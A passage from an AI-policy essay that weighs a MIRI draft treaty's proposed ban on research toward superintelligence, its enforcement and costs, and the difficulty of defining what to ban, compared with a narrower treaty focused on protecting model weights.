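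The MIRI draft goes further and tries to reduce g itself. It would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training. States would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban cut g from 10 to 2, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train an equivalent of Model A after 5.6 years instead of 1.7. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

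The drawbacks would be serious. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would mean forgoing useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Researchers could also move to countries that refused to cooperate, and interviews would reveal much less if AI systems did the research.

It would also be hard to decide what to ban. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress may come from better training data, which a ban on new algorithms would not cover. A ban on improving data would restrict the everyday work of a large industry, where one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

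States might accept these burdens if they were trying to prevent superintelligence for decades, as MIRI proposes. The same burdens would be out of proportion for a treaty that only aimed to keep Model A's weights from thieves. Such a treaty should assume that others will build models that match Model A within a few years at most, and require Model A's developer to help software companies and health agencies prepare before then.
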